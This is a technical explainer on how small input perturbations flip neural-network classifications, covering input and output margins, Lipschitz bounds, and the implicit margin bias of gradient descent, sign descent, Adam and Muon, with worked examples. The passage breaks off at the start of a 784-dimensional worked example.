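# Small input perturbations and the separation margin in neural networks trained by backpropagation

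## Perturbations, decision boundaries and margins

A neural network classifier is sensitive to small perturbations when a slight change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, changes the class the network assigns. This can happen even if the network classifies the original input and all of its training data correctly, because the input lies close to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. Researchers have known of the effect in image networks since 2013 and can reduce it by training directly for robustness. It is less clear why ordinary training leaves inputs so near the boundary when the classes themselves are far apart, and whether the boundary can be moved away from the inputs without changing the training objective.

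### How gradient training fits a classifier

A network consists of neurons in layers. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives the standard account, in which a neuron takes a list of numbers x, forms the weighted sum w·x + b and applies a fixed activation function to the result. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer produces one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. With only two classes, a single score F(x) is enough, and its sign gives the class.

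Training chooses the network's parameters, the weights w and biases b, by minimising an objective, usually a loss summed over labelled examples. The two most relevant losses here are squared error and cross-entropy. Squared error is the squared difference between the scores and target values, such as +1 and −1 for two classes. Cross-entropy uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities, exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and then takes −log of the probability of the correct class. With two classes, if the correct class's score exceeds the other's by m, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^−m). Both losses depend only on the scores at the training examples, and neither has a term for an example's distance from the boundary.

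Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step takes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Backpropagation computes those derivatives by applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. It does not itself bias training toward any particular solution, so "trained by backpropagation" is shorthand for gradient descent on some loss. If such training tends to produce fragile solutions, the cause must lie in the loss, the data, the architecture, the starting weights or the steps themselves.

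### Small changes and how to measure them

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues took neural networks that performed well on unseen test images and searched for a small change to each image that would increase the network's prediction error. They found imperceptible changes that altered the predicted class. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described the altered images as the product of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and argued that networks were vulnerable to them mainly because of their linear character. Earlier explanations had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting.

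Whether a perturbation δ is small depends on the norm, the rule used to measure its size. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the coordinates. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. The two can rank perturbations differently. In a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 has l-infinity size 0.1 and l2 size 2.8, while changing one pixel by 1 has size 1 in both norms. A claim that a network withstands perturbations of size 0.1 therefore means little without the norm and the pixel scale.

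The choice of direction matters just as much. A worst-case perturbation is the most damaging one of its size, while a random perturbation is drawn from a distribution, such as Gaussian noise. Suppose the score is linear, F(x) = w·x + b, in d dimensions. An l2 step of length r along w changes the score by r‖w‖, while a step of the same length in a random direction typically changes it by only about r‖w‖/√d. For the 784-pixel image above, √d is 28, so random noise has to be roughly 28 times longer to change the score by the same amount. Stability under random noise is therefore weak evidence of stability under worst-case perturbations.

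### The boundary and the input margin

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, write it for each pair of classes as the set where the two scores tie, and take the distance from an input to it as the size of the smallest displacement that produces a tie. The input margin of a correctly classified input is this distance to the nearest change of class, and the minimal margin is the smallest input margin over a given set of examples. (Much of the literature, Elsayed and colleagues included, calls the minimal margin simply "the margin".)

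For a linear classifier with two classes the l2 input margin has an exact formula:

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

The score changes fastest along the direction of w, at a rate of ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so the shortest distance from x to a score of zero is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1). The score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the input margin is 1. The nearest boundary point is one unit from x in the direction opposite to w, at (2, 1) − (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0. In the l-infinity norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, here 7, and the margin falls to 5/7. This divisor helps to explain why classifiers with high-dimensional inputs are vulnerable to small perturbations. Hundreds of weights of similar size have a large absolute sum, so a tiny change to every coordinate can cancel a sizeable score.

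A deep network has no such formula. Elsayed and colleagues regard the exact input margin as intractable, so they approximate the distance by treating the scores as linear near x. The approximation is the difference between the scores divided by the norm of the difference between their gradients.

### What class separation allows

If a classifier makes no mistakes on a data set, its minimal margin on that set is at most half the class separation, which is the smallest distance between two examples of different classes. Take two examples of different classes a distance s apart. The classifier assigns only one class to their midpoint, so that class differs from the label of at least one of the two examples. Moving that example to the midpoint is a perturbation of size s/2 that changes its predicted class, so its input margin is at most s/2. Applying this to the closest pair of examples from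 different classes gives the bound. The argument holds for any network and any norm.

A network can reach the ceiling in principle. Petersen and Zech prove that for any finite set of examples in two classes, there is a ReLU network that classifies them all correctly and has no adversarial example within a radius of s/2, measured in the norm used in their construction. Its depth needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of examples, and its width with the number of examples times the dimension. The theorem does not show that gradient descent would find such a network.

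Class separation does not guarantee any particular input margin. Suppose there is a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative example at (−1, 0). The separation is 2, so a classifier that labels both correctly can have a smallest margin of at most 1. The classifier F(x) = x₁ has a margin of 1 at both examples. The classifier F(x) = x₁ + 10x₂ gives them the same scores, +1 and −1, because their second coordinate is zero, but its input margins are 1/√101, or about 0.1. Any loss that depends only on the scores at these examples has the same value for both classifiers.

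Gradient descent never changes the second weight, because the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is proportional to x₂, which is zero throughout the data. Training under squared error therefore ends with the fragile classifier if the second weight starts at 10 and with the robust one if it starts at zero. This dependence on the algorithm and its starting point is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

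Petersen and Zech give a version of the same construction in any number of dimensions. Their data all lie on one line through the origin, and the classifier's weight vector points mostly at right angles to that line. The classifier correctly classifies every input the data distribution can produce, but each one has an adversarial example close by, off the line. More data from the same distribution would not reveal this flaw.

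### Why a large output margin can mislead

The output margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Computing it takes one evaluation of the network, but a large value does not by itself show that an input is safe from small perturbations. Multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies every output margin by ten, but the scores still tie at the same inputs, so the decision boundary and every input margin stay the same.

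This kind of growth lowers the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the loss is about 0.31 at an output margin of 1 and about 0.00005 at an output margin of 10. So gradient descent can keep reducing the loss on examples the network already classifies correctly by enlarging the weights, without increasing their distance from the decision boundary.

Fixing the size of the last layer's weights does not remove the ambiguity in the margin's scale. Szymanski, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of the optimisation of the margin distribution on generalisation in deep architectures*, consider a final classifier whose weight vector has length one and whose input is the features computed by earlier layers. If those layers scale up all the features by the same factor, and the bias grows to match, the average margin in feature space can be made arbitrarily large without changing any classification.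 Distances in feature space therefore cannot be used in place of distances in the input space.

One remedy is to correct the output margin for the size of all the weights. The smallest corrected margin on the training set is the parameter-space margin. For a linear classifier, dividing by ‖w‖ makes it exactly equal to the minimal margin. In a network with hidden layers the two can differ, because the size of the weights is only an indirect measure of how steeply the scores change around a particular input.

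### From output margin to input margin

Steepness is what links the two margins. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest ratio between a change in its scores and the change in input that caused it. (For cross-entropy networks, the scores are those before the softmax.) With both changes in the l2 norm, a perturbation δ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖. Suppose it lowers the correct class's score by a and raises some rival's by c. Then a² + c² is at most L²‖δ‖², and under that limit the sum a + c is largest when a and c are equal, which makes it √2 L‖δ‖. As long as this is smaller than the output margin, no rival can overtake the correct class. Hence

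input margin ≥ output margin / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this inequality in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. It avoids the scaling problem because multiplying the scores by ten also multiplies L by ten. When a single score decides between two classes, the factor of √2 drops out. For a linear classifier, L is ‖w‖ and the bound matches the exact formula.

The constant changes in other norms. When both inputs and scores use the l-infinity norm, the correct score can fall by L‖δ‖ while a rival rises by the same amount, so the output margin is divided by 2L. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) gives a weaker condition for this case, requiring only an output margin above Lε/2 for perturbations smaller than ε, which appears to be a slip. A classifier on the real line with scores x and −x has L = 1 in this norm. At x = 1 its output margin is 2 and its input margin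 is 1, yet the printed condition would certify it against any perturbation smaller than 4. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still uses the argument, stating the guarantee for a general norm with a constant in place of √2.

The bound is often loose because L is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and the network may be much flatter around the input in question. Computing L exactly is also usually infeasible, since the problem is NP-hard, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Multiplying together upper bounds for the separate layers takes less computation, but it can loosen the bound further, because the layers need not all attain their steepest slopes along the same direction, and the product can grow exponentially with depth. Luo and colleagues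 also report that standard dot-product attention, the central component of transformer networks, has no finite global L, so the inequality gives no bound for it.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose each step of the bound was on a small convolutional network with ordinary training, using a variant that treats the last layer separately. Their computed upper bound on L was about 39.9 times their estimate of the true global constant. The step from the global to the local constant accounted for a factor of only 1.13, and the step from there to the smallest perturbation that an attack could find accounted for 1.82. The median certified radius was 0.012, and the median successful attack had size 0.97. The true median input margin lies between these figures, which differ by a factor of about eighty, mostly because of the layer-by-layer estimate of L. This breakdown is approximate, since they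 estimated the constants from the largest gradients they found, but a small certified radius is clearly poor evidence that an input is fragile.

### When the training objective is unchanged

With the same network design, Tsuzuku and colleagues raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02 by building the Lipschitz bound L into training. This radius is larger than the median successful attack on the ordinary network, so the same architecture and data allow a larger median margin than ordinary training produced. But their method adds √2 cL to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where c is the radius they want to certify, so training minimises a different quantity. It is harder to determine how far the margin can grow when training minimises the original loss.

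An objective counts as unchanged if training minimises the same loss over the same examples and labels, with no added penalty. The optimiser, step size, starting weights and architecture may vary, and the network may be modified after training. The baseline is standard training, meaning gradient descent on the ordinary loss over unperturbed examples.

Several well-known methods fail this test. Elsayed and colleagues replace the loss with one that penalises examples for lying too near the boundary. Yoshida and Miyato's method, as described by Luo and colleagues, keeps the task loss but adds a penalty on the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the layer's Lipschitz constant. Weight decay also fails when it is a penalty on the squared weights. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value is a borderline case. It adds no term to the loss and restricts which functions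 the network can express, so it belongs with changes of architecture.

Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues used in an early form, trains a network on worst-case perturbed inputs. The loss formula for each input may stay the same, but the objective changes because training now minimises the loss at the most damaging point near each example.

Random perturbations under the same loss formula are easier to mistake for an unchanged objective. Suppose training adds fresh noise to each input, or to the signals in a hidden layer, and keeps the labels and the loss function as they were. The code that computes the loss is identical. The quantity that training minimises on average is not, as a linear model with squared error makes plain. If the noise δ has mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate, the expected loss on an example with target y is

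(w·x + b − y)² + σ²‖w‖².

The second term penalizes large weights, even though the objective contains no explicit penalty. In the two-point example above, where gradient descent on clean inputs left the second weight at its starting value, this term would shrink that weight towards zero, moving the boundary away from the data. The effect of noise has no such simple form for deep networks and other losses, but the loss is still an average over perturbed signals rather than a sum over the original examples. Training with noise therefore changes the objective while keeping the same loss formula, which puts it between standard training and adversarial training.

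## Theory: the margin of linear classifiers trained by gradient descent

With squared error, gradient descent on the two-point example above leaves the second weight at its initial value, so the initialization determines whether the classifier is fragile or robust. The logistic loss (the two-class cross-entropy) never reaches zero at finite weights, so on linearly separable data, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights for as long as training runs. The direction in which they grow does not depend on their initial values, and for linear classifiers it is known exactly.

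### The limit of gradient descent

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a classifier without a bias, F(x) = w·x, on data that some hyperplane through the origin separates. They proved that for any starting weights, and any constant step size below a limit set by the data, the weights after t steps have the form

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

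Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest, so the first term eventually dominates and the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ.

A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) finds ŵ. The nearest training example has a score of exactly 1 under ŵ, so its distance from the boundary is 1/‖ŵ‖. Because ŵ is the shortest admissible vector, this is the largest possible minimal margin. Gradient descent therefore approaches the most robust linear classifier in the l2 norm, even though the loss has no term for the margin or the size of the weights.

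This happens because the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient. For an example with a large score m, the derivative of the logistic loss has size close to e^−m. Under the exponential loss e^−m, which has the same tail, an example with a score of 1 counts e ≈ 2.7 times as much as one with a score of 2. Once the weight vector is ten times as long, the scores are 10 and 20, and the nearer example counts about 22,000 times as much. Each later step is therefore almost entirely a combination of the nearest examples, the support vectors. As the weights grow, these steps outweigh the initial weights and the early updates. The limiting direction is then a non-negative combination of support vectors, which is the condition that identifies the SVM solution.

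The same argument gives the logarithmic growth rate. If the score of a support vector grows as log t, its contribution to the gradient is e^(−log t) = 1/t, and steps of size 1/t add up to log t.

### How slowly the margin grows

The loss falls as 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the gap between the current margin and the largest possible one shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps. For example, halving the gap that remains after a thousand steps takes a million steps in total, and halving it again takes a trillion.

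The two-point example has training points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and starts from the classifier x₁ + 10x₂. Under the logistic loss the second weight still never changes, but the first grows without limit, so the margin w₁/√(w₁² + 100) tends to its best value of 1. By direct calculation with a step size of 1, the margin reaches 0.5 after about 160 steps and 0.9 after about 460 million, when the loss is around two billionths. The theorem holds in the limit, but a classifier trained for an ordinary number of steps can keep much of its initial sensitivity to small perturbations.

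The slow rate comes from the constant step size, not the objective. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, proved that with n examples and a constant step size on the exponential loss, the weights approach the best direction at a rate of ln(n)/ln(t), and that no better rate holds in general. They also proved a rate of 1/t for the same loss with a more aggressive step-size schedule.

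Soudry and colleagues also looked for signs of slow margin growth in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the norm of the last layer's weights doubled. The error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, even though the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They took this pattern to mean that some kind of margin was still improving. The pattern is weak evidence about input margins because they did not measure the distance from any image to the decision boundary.

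### The bias as one more weight

Most classifiers have a bias b, which is usually fitted into the theorem by appending a constant 1 to every input and treating b as its weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still uses this convention. The theorem then holds in the augmented space, but Soudry and colleagues point out that the limit minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the SVM minimises ‖w‖² alone. Gradient descent therefore maximises the distance to the boundary in the augmented space, as if a perturbation could also change the appended 1.

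Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, argued that this difference can make the margin in the input space drastically smaller than the best one. Their theorem applies to separable training points that lie in an affine subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that need not pass through the origin. The margin after minimising the cross-entropy by gradient descent is then at most

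1 / √(1/γ² + B² Σ Δₖ²).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- γ is the largest margin that any linear classifier can achieve on the data, which the SVM attains.
- Δₖ is the coordinate that all the training points, of both classes, share along a direction rₖ. The directions rₖ have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the sum runs over all of them.
- B is the final bias, after rescaling w and b together so that the smallest value of w·x in one class exceeds the largest in the other by exactly 2.

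The proof uses the fact that the limit is a combination of support vectors. The coefficients that give w from the support vectors also give B from the appended 1s. Since every support vector has the coordinate Δₖ along rₖ, the component of w along rₖ must be BΔₖ. This component makes w longer but doesn't help separate the classes, because all the points have the same coordinate in that direction. The rest of w must separate the classes on its own, so its length is at least 1/γ. Adding the squared lengths of the components gives the bound.

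*Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (Nar and Sastry, 2019) restates the bound so that only the support vectors need to share the coordinates Δₖ. The other training points can lie anywhere farther from the boundary, because their contribution to the gradient shrinks toward zero.

### A worked example

Two points are enough to show the size of the effect. The arithmetic from here to the end of the discussion of dimension does not come from the papers. Suppose (1, 11) is in the positive class and (1, 9) is in the negative class. The points are 2 apart, so no classifier can have a margin above 1, and the horizontal boundary x₂ = 10 achieves it.

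Gradient descent minimises w₁² + w₂² + b² subject to scores of at least +1 and at most −1:

w₁ + 11w₂ + b ≥ 1 and w₁ + 9w₂ + b ≤ −1.

At the minimum both hold with equality. Subtracting one from the other gives w₂ = 1, so w₁ + b = −10. Because w₁ and b are penalised equally, the penalty is smallest when they are equal, which gives w = (−5, 1) and b = −5. The margin is 1/‖w‖ = 1/√26, or about 0.20, a fifth of the best possible. Moving the positive point from (1, 11) to about (1.19, 10.96) brings it to the boundary, and almost all of that movement is along the first coordinate, which carries no information about the class. The bound is exact here, since γ = 1, B = −5 and the single shared coordinate Δ = 1 give 1/√(1 + 25).

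Suppose the bias now has a learning rate 100 times that of the weights, with the loss, examples and labels unchanged. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, give the limit for separate learning rates η for the weights and η′ for the bias, in which gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + ρb². They print ρ as (η/η′)², but a change of variable gives η/η′. Writing b = sc with s² = η′/η turns the two updates into ordinary gradient descent on w and c at the single rate η, which minimises ‖w‖² + c², and c² = (η/η′)b². With ρ = 0.01, nearly all of the −10 goes into the bias, so that w₁ ≈ −0.099 and b ≈ −9.90. The margin rises to 1/√1.0098, or about 0.995. The printed formula would bring it even closer to 1. The faster bias roughly halves the largest step size that the theorem of Soudry and colleagues allows for these two points, which is a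 small drawback compared with a fivefold gain in margin.

Subtracting the mean from the data is a more familiar remedy. It works for the two points, which become (0, 1) and (0, −1) and need no bias. Nar and Sastry object that the support vectors can be off-centre even when the data as a whole are not. For example, adding a third point, (−2, −20), to the negative class makes the mean of the data zero. Under w = (−5, 1) and b = −5, the new point has a score of −15, so it is not a support vector and the solution does not change. The margin remains 0.20, and the best possible margin is still 1.

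Nar and Sastry go too far when they conclude from this objection that training with cross-entropy on low-dimensional data unavoidably gives a poor margin. They argue that centring the support vectors would require knowing them in advance, but using a higher learning rate for the bias does not require this. As the ratio η′/η grows, the limit approaches the SVM solution on any separable data set.

### Does low dimension make the margin worse?

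Nar and colleagues remark that the margin is more likely to be poor as the dimension of the subspace containing the data falls, because there are then more directions rₖ and the sum S = ΣΔₖ² can become large. Nar and Sastry make the stronger claim that the margin gets even smaller as the dimension decreases.

The claim does not hold in general. When the directions rₖ span the subspace's orthogonal complement, S is the squared distance from the origin to the subspace, regardless of the number of directions. For example, data on a line through the origin have dimension one, the lowest possible for more than one point, yet every Δₖ is zero and so is the penalty B²S.

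A larger S does not always reduce the margin either, because B depends on S. Generalise the example by placing the two points at a + 1 and a − 1 along the useful coordinate and giving them any number of shared constant coordinates, whose squares add up to S. The same minimisation gives B = −a/(1 + S), so the penalty is

B²S = a²S/(1 + S)².

This is zero at S = 0, peaks at a²/4 when S = 1, and falls back towards zero as S grows. The original example, with a = 10 and S = 1, is at the peak. If the shared coordinate is 10 instead of 1, then S = 100 and the margin is 0.71. The margin is 0.94 for 784-pixel images in which 783 pixels always equal 1, although according to the remark such data should be close to the worst case, since they lie on a line in a very high-dimensional space. The constant pixels act as hundreds of extra biases, so the offset can be spread over them with only a tiny weight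 on each. The margin in the original example is small because the origin is badly placed, with an offset a that is large compared with the gap between the classes and an S near 1.

### From linear classifiers to network features

The last layer of a network is itself a linear classifier, whose inputs are the features computed by the penultimate layer. Nar and colleagues argued that these features tend to be low-dimensional, so the bound should apply to them. They trained a four-layer convolutional network with ReLU activations to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes and examined its 84 penultimate features. When they trained with momentum (a form of gradient descent that carries over part of each previous step), the features had rank 2. When they used the Adam optimiser or batch normalisation (which rescales signals inside the network during training), the first 20 of 84 principal components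 accounted for almost all the variance.

Some theory supports the observation. Nar and colleagues proved that the features have rank at most 1 if the penultimate layer is linear and its weight matrix starts at zero, though people don't normally initialise networks this way. Nar and Sastry proved a related result without assuming a zero start for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. They showed that every weight matrix tends to rank 1 if the data are separable by a hyperplane through the origin and the weights converge in direction under continuous-time gradient descent on the cross-entropy.

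The step from low rank to a small margin is much weaker. Features of rank 2 in the strict sense lie in a plane through the origin, where every Δₖ is zero, so the bound gives no penalty. If the rank refers to features with their mean subtracted, the plane may not pass through the origin. The penalty then depends on the plane's distance from the origin and on B, and Nar and colleagues report neither for the network. The theorem also assumes fixed inputs, whereas the features change throughout training.

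Distances in feature space also do not carry over to the input space. Nar and colleagues trained a network with a logistic loss on the differences between features of opposite classes, a form of what they call differential training. This method finds the largest margin for linear classifiers, but in the network it did not produce a large margin in the input space.

### The optimiser decides which norm's margin is largest

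The l2 norm appears in these results because gradient descent is steepest descent in the l2 norm. Steepest descent can use any norm, and takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length in that norm. In the l-infinity norm, it is sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of its derivative. In the l1 norm, the sum of absolute values, it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight whose derivative is largest in absolute value.

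Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that steepest descent in any norm maximises the margin in the limit if the data are separable, the loss is exponential and the steps are small enough. The margin here is the smallest score divided by that norm of the weights. As with gradient descent, its limit does not depend on the starting weights.

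Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) applied this to robustness in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*. Each norm on the weights corresponds to a dual norm on the perturbations. For instance, the l-infinity input margin is the score divided by the l1 norm of the weights. Coordinate descent therefore gives the linear classifier most robust to l-infinity perturbations, sign gradient descent gives the one most robust to l1 perturbations, and gradient descent gives the one most robust to l2 perturbations.

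A positive example at (2, 1) and a negative one at (−2, −1) show the differences. These values are again calculated directly, for classifiers that start from zero weights.

| Training method | Direction of w | l1 input margin | l2 input margin | l-infinity input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.50 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 3.00 | 2.12 | 1.50 |
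| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The differences are modest in two dimensions but can be large in many. Suppose inputs have 784 coordinates, with the first equal to ±28 and the others to ±1, depending on the class. Coordinate descent reaches the largest possible l-infinity margin, 28, which is half the distance between the classes in that norm. Gradient descent reaches an l-infinity margin of only 1.93, because it also puts weight on the 783 weak coordinates, and a perturbation can change all of them at once. So even when gradient descent finds the largest possible l2 margin, inputs can lie close to the boundary in the norm that researchers most often use for images.

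Faghri and colleagues acknowledge that their result leaves out the bias and suggest either appending a constant to the inputs or removing the mean. Appending a constant reintroduces the augmented-space problem, and the three-point example above shows that removing the mean is not always enough.

Optimisers that adapt their steps to past gradients are harder to characterise. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that the limit of AdaGrad, an early example, can depend on the starting weights and the step size. Adam divides a running average of each derivative by a running estimate of its size plus a small stability constant ε. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) recounts earlier work showing that Adam without ε maximises the same margin as sign gradient descent. This margin is often called the l-infinity margin because that norm is applied to the weights,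 but maximising it gives robustness to l1 perturbations. In the 784-coordinate example, the classifier that maximises it has an l-infinity input margin of only 1.03.

In practice ε is positive, and Adam's limit is then the l2 solution of ordinary gradient descent. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) analyzed how long Adam takes to approach this limit when it uses the whole data set at each step and the step size shrinks as t^−a. While the gradients are large compared with ε, Adam behaves like sign gradient descent. For a between 1/3 and 1, its updates become proportional to the gradient after a number of steps of order (log(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)), but by then the weight vector is so long that its direction hardly changes. Reaching a fixed l2 margin above that of the sign-like solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, or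 exponentially in 1/ε if the step size shrinks as 1/t. At the common default ε = 10⁻⁸ and a = 1/2, the first expression is about 340 before constants, while 1/ε is 100 million. These results are asymptotic for small ε, but they suggest that the l2 limit has little bearing on a classifier trained with Adam for a realistic time.

Muon is an optimiser that orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) reports that Muon with exact orthogonalisation maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm, and examines when it stops doing so. For a linear classifier, the spectral norm of the weight matrix is the Lipschitz constant L. Muon's limit therefore has the largest guaranteed radius, output margin/(√2 L), that any linear classifier without a bias term can have on the training set, although its actual input margin need not be the largest.

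All these margins are measured on training examples, and *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) cautions that an optimiser's implicit bias does not by itself show that the optimiser will do better on new data. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the analysis to some nonlinear networks, but there the bias is towards points that satisfy the first-order conditions for maximising the margin in parameter space. These points need not maximise that margin, and they need not give a large input margin.

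## Theory: why two-layer networks can settle on fragile solutions

For a linear classifier without a bias, the parameter-space margin equals the l2 input margin, so gradient descent increases both. This equality does not hold in general for networks with a hidden layer. Gradient training still increases the parameter-space margin of a ReLU network, but on some data this leads to a decision boundary close to every training example, even though the classes are far apart and a much more robust network of the same kind fits the data equally well.

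### What gradient training maximises in a network

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the linear theory to homogeneous networks. In a homogeneous network, multiplying every parameter by a positive number c multiplies the score by c^H, for some fixed order H. A two-layer ReLU network with the score

F(x) = Σ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

has order 2, because doubling all the parameters doubles the output of the hidden layer and the output weights double it again. Deeper ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no biases, and their order is the number of layers. Rescaling the parameters never moves the decision boundary, so only the direction of the full parameter vector θ matters for classification. With two classes, labels y = ±1 and a single score, the output margin is yF(x). The parameter-space margin is then the smallest output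 margin on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^H.

The theory mostly concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose the loss is logistic or exponential and falls low enough during training to guarantee that the network classifies every example correctly. Lyu and Li proved that from then on, a smoothed version of the parameter-space margin never decreases. For the exponential loss, the smoothed version is log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^H. It approaches the true margin as the weights grow, because the examples with the smallest output margins come to dominate the loss.

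They also identified where the direction of θ can end up. Any limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢF(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Finding the smallest weights that give every example an output margin of at least 1 is the same as maximizing the parameter-space margin. Ji and Telgarsky completed the theorem in 2020 by proving that the direction of the weights converges to a single limit.

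A point that satisfies the first-order conditions, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, is a KKT point. At a KKT point, every output margin is at least 1, and θ is a linear combination of the derivatives of the output margins with respect to θ, with non-negative coefficients. Only examples with an output margin of exactly 1 can have a non-zero coefficient. For a linear classifier, the derivative of the score with respect to w is x, so this is the support-vector condition and it guarantees the largest margin. In a network, the score is not linear in θ, and the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the largest margin.

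The parameter-space margin grows slowly. In a two-layer network, ‖θ‖ grows as the square root of log t. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With a constant step size of 0.01, the margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they let the step size grow as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs.

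They reported that longer training also made the networks noticeably more robust to l2 perturbations, on both training and test images. They had reason to expect this because the parameter-space margin sets a lower bound on the input margin, although the input margin can fall even while that bound rises.

### Data on which the two margins conflict

Earlier theorems showed that ReLU networks with random weights have small adversarial perturbations, but we can infer little from those results about trained networks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, instead studied KKT points for two-layer ReLU networks. They assumed that the m training inputs in d dimensions have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is small compared with d. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal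 with high probability. Any two of the inputs are about √(2d) apart, so the minimal margin could be as large as about half that distance, or 0.7√d.

It is easy to construct a network that comes within a constant factor of this ceiling, using one hidden neuron per training example. Each neuron's weights point towards its example, and a negative bias keeps its output at zero on all the others. A small perturbation then affects only one neuron's output. If no two inputs have an inner product larger than cd in absolute value, this network withstands every perturbation of length up to (1 − c)√d/4.

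Gradient flow does not converge to this network. Vardi and colleagues proved that for every KKT point there is a single vector z that flips the whole training set. Subtracting z from any positive example changes its predicted class, and so does adding z to any negative example. The vector is a multiple of

Σ yᵢxᵢ,

the sum of the positive inputs minus the sum of the negative ones. If neither class is too small, its length is at most of order √(d/m). When m grows in proportion to d, this length stays constant, while the margin of the constructed network grows as √d.

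This direction is so damaging because of the KKT conditions, which make each hidden neuron's weight vector a combination of training inputs. If the neuron's output weight is positive, the coefficients are non-negative on positive examples and non-positive on negative ones, so the weight vector has a positive inner product with Σ yᵢxᵢ when the inputs are close enough to orthogonal. Subtracting z from a positive example therefore lowers the input to neurons with positive output weights and raises the input to those with negative output weights. Some of the latter may start with negative inputs, where a ReLU outputs zero, so the proof uses part of z to raise those inputs to zero and the rest to push them above it. The perturbation can be short because it uses many directions. Steps of size ε along m orthogonal directions have a combined length of only ε√m, but they can change the score by an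 amount proportional to εm.

The theorem holds for any width, and for any starting weights from which training reaches a low enough loss. Since z depends only on the data, the same perturbation works against every network that gradient flow could produce. This matches earlier empirical findings that one perturbation can fool a network on many inputs, and that a perturbation found for one network often fools another.

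The main restriction is on the size of the data set. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two inputs, the theorem requires

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

With exactly orthogonal inputs in 784 dimensions, this allows 261 examples. With random inputs, it allows only about √d, up to a logarithmic factor.

### A worked example in 784 dimensions

Suppose a training set has 784 inputs, split evenly between two classes, and each input has a different coordinate equal to 28 and the rest zero. Any two inputs are 28√2, or about 39.6, apart, so no classifier can have a minimal margin above 19.8. Vardi and colleagues use the same kind of data to explain their theorem, and the robust network below is their construction. The averaging networks and the arithmetic for 784 dimensions do not come from their paper.

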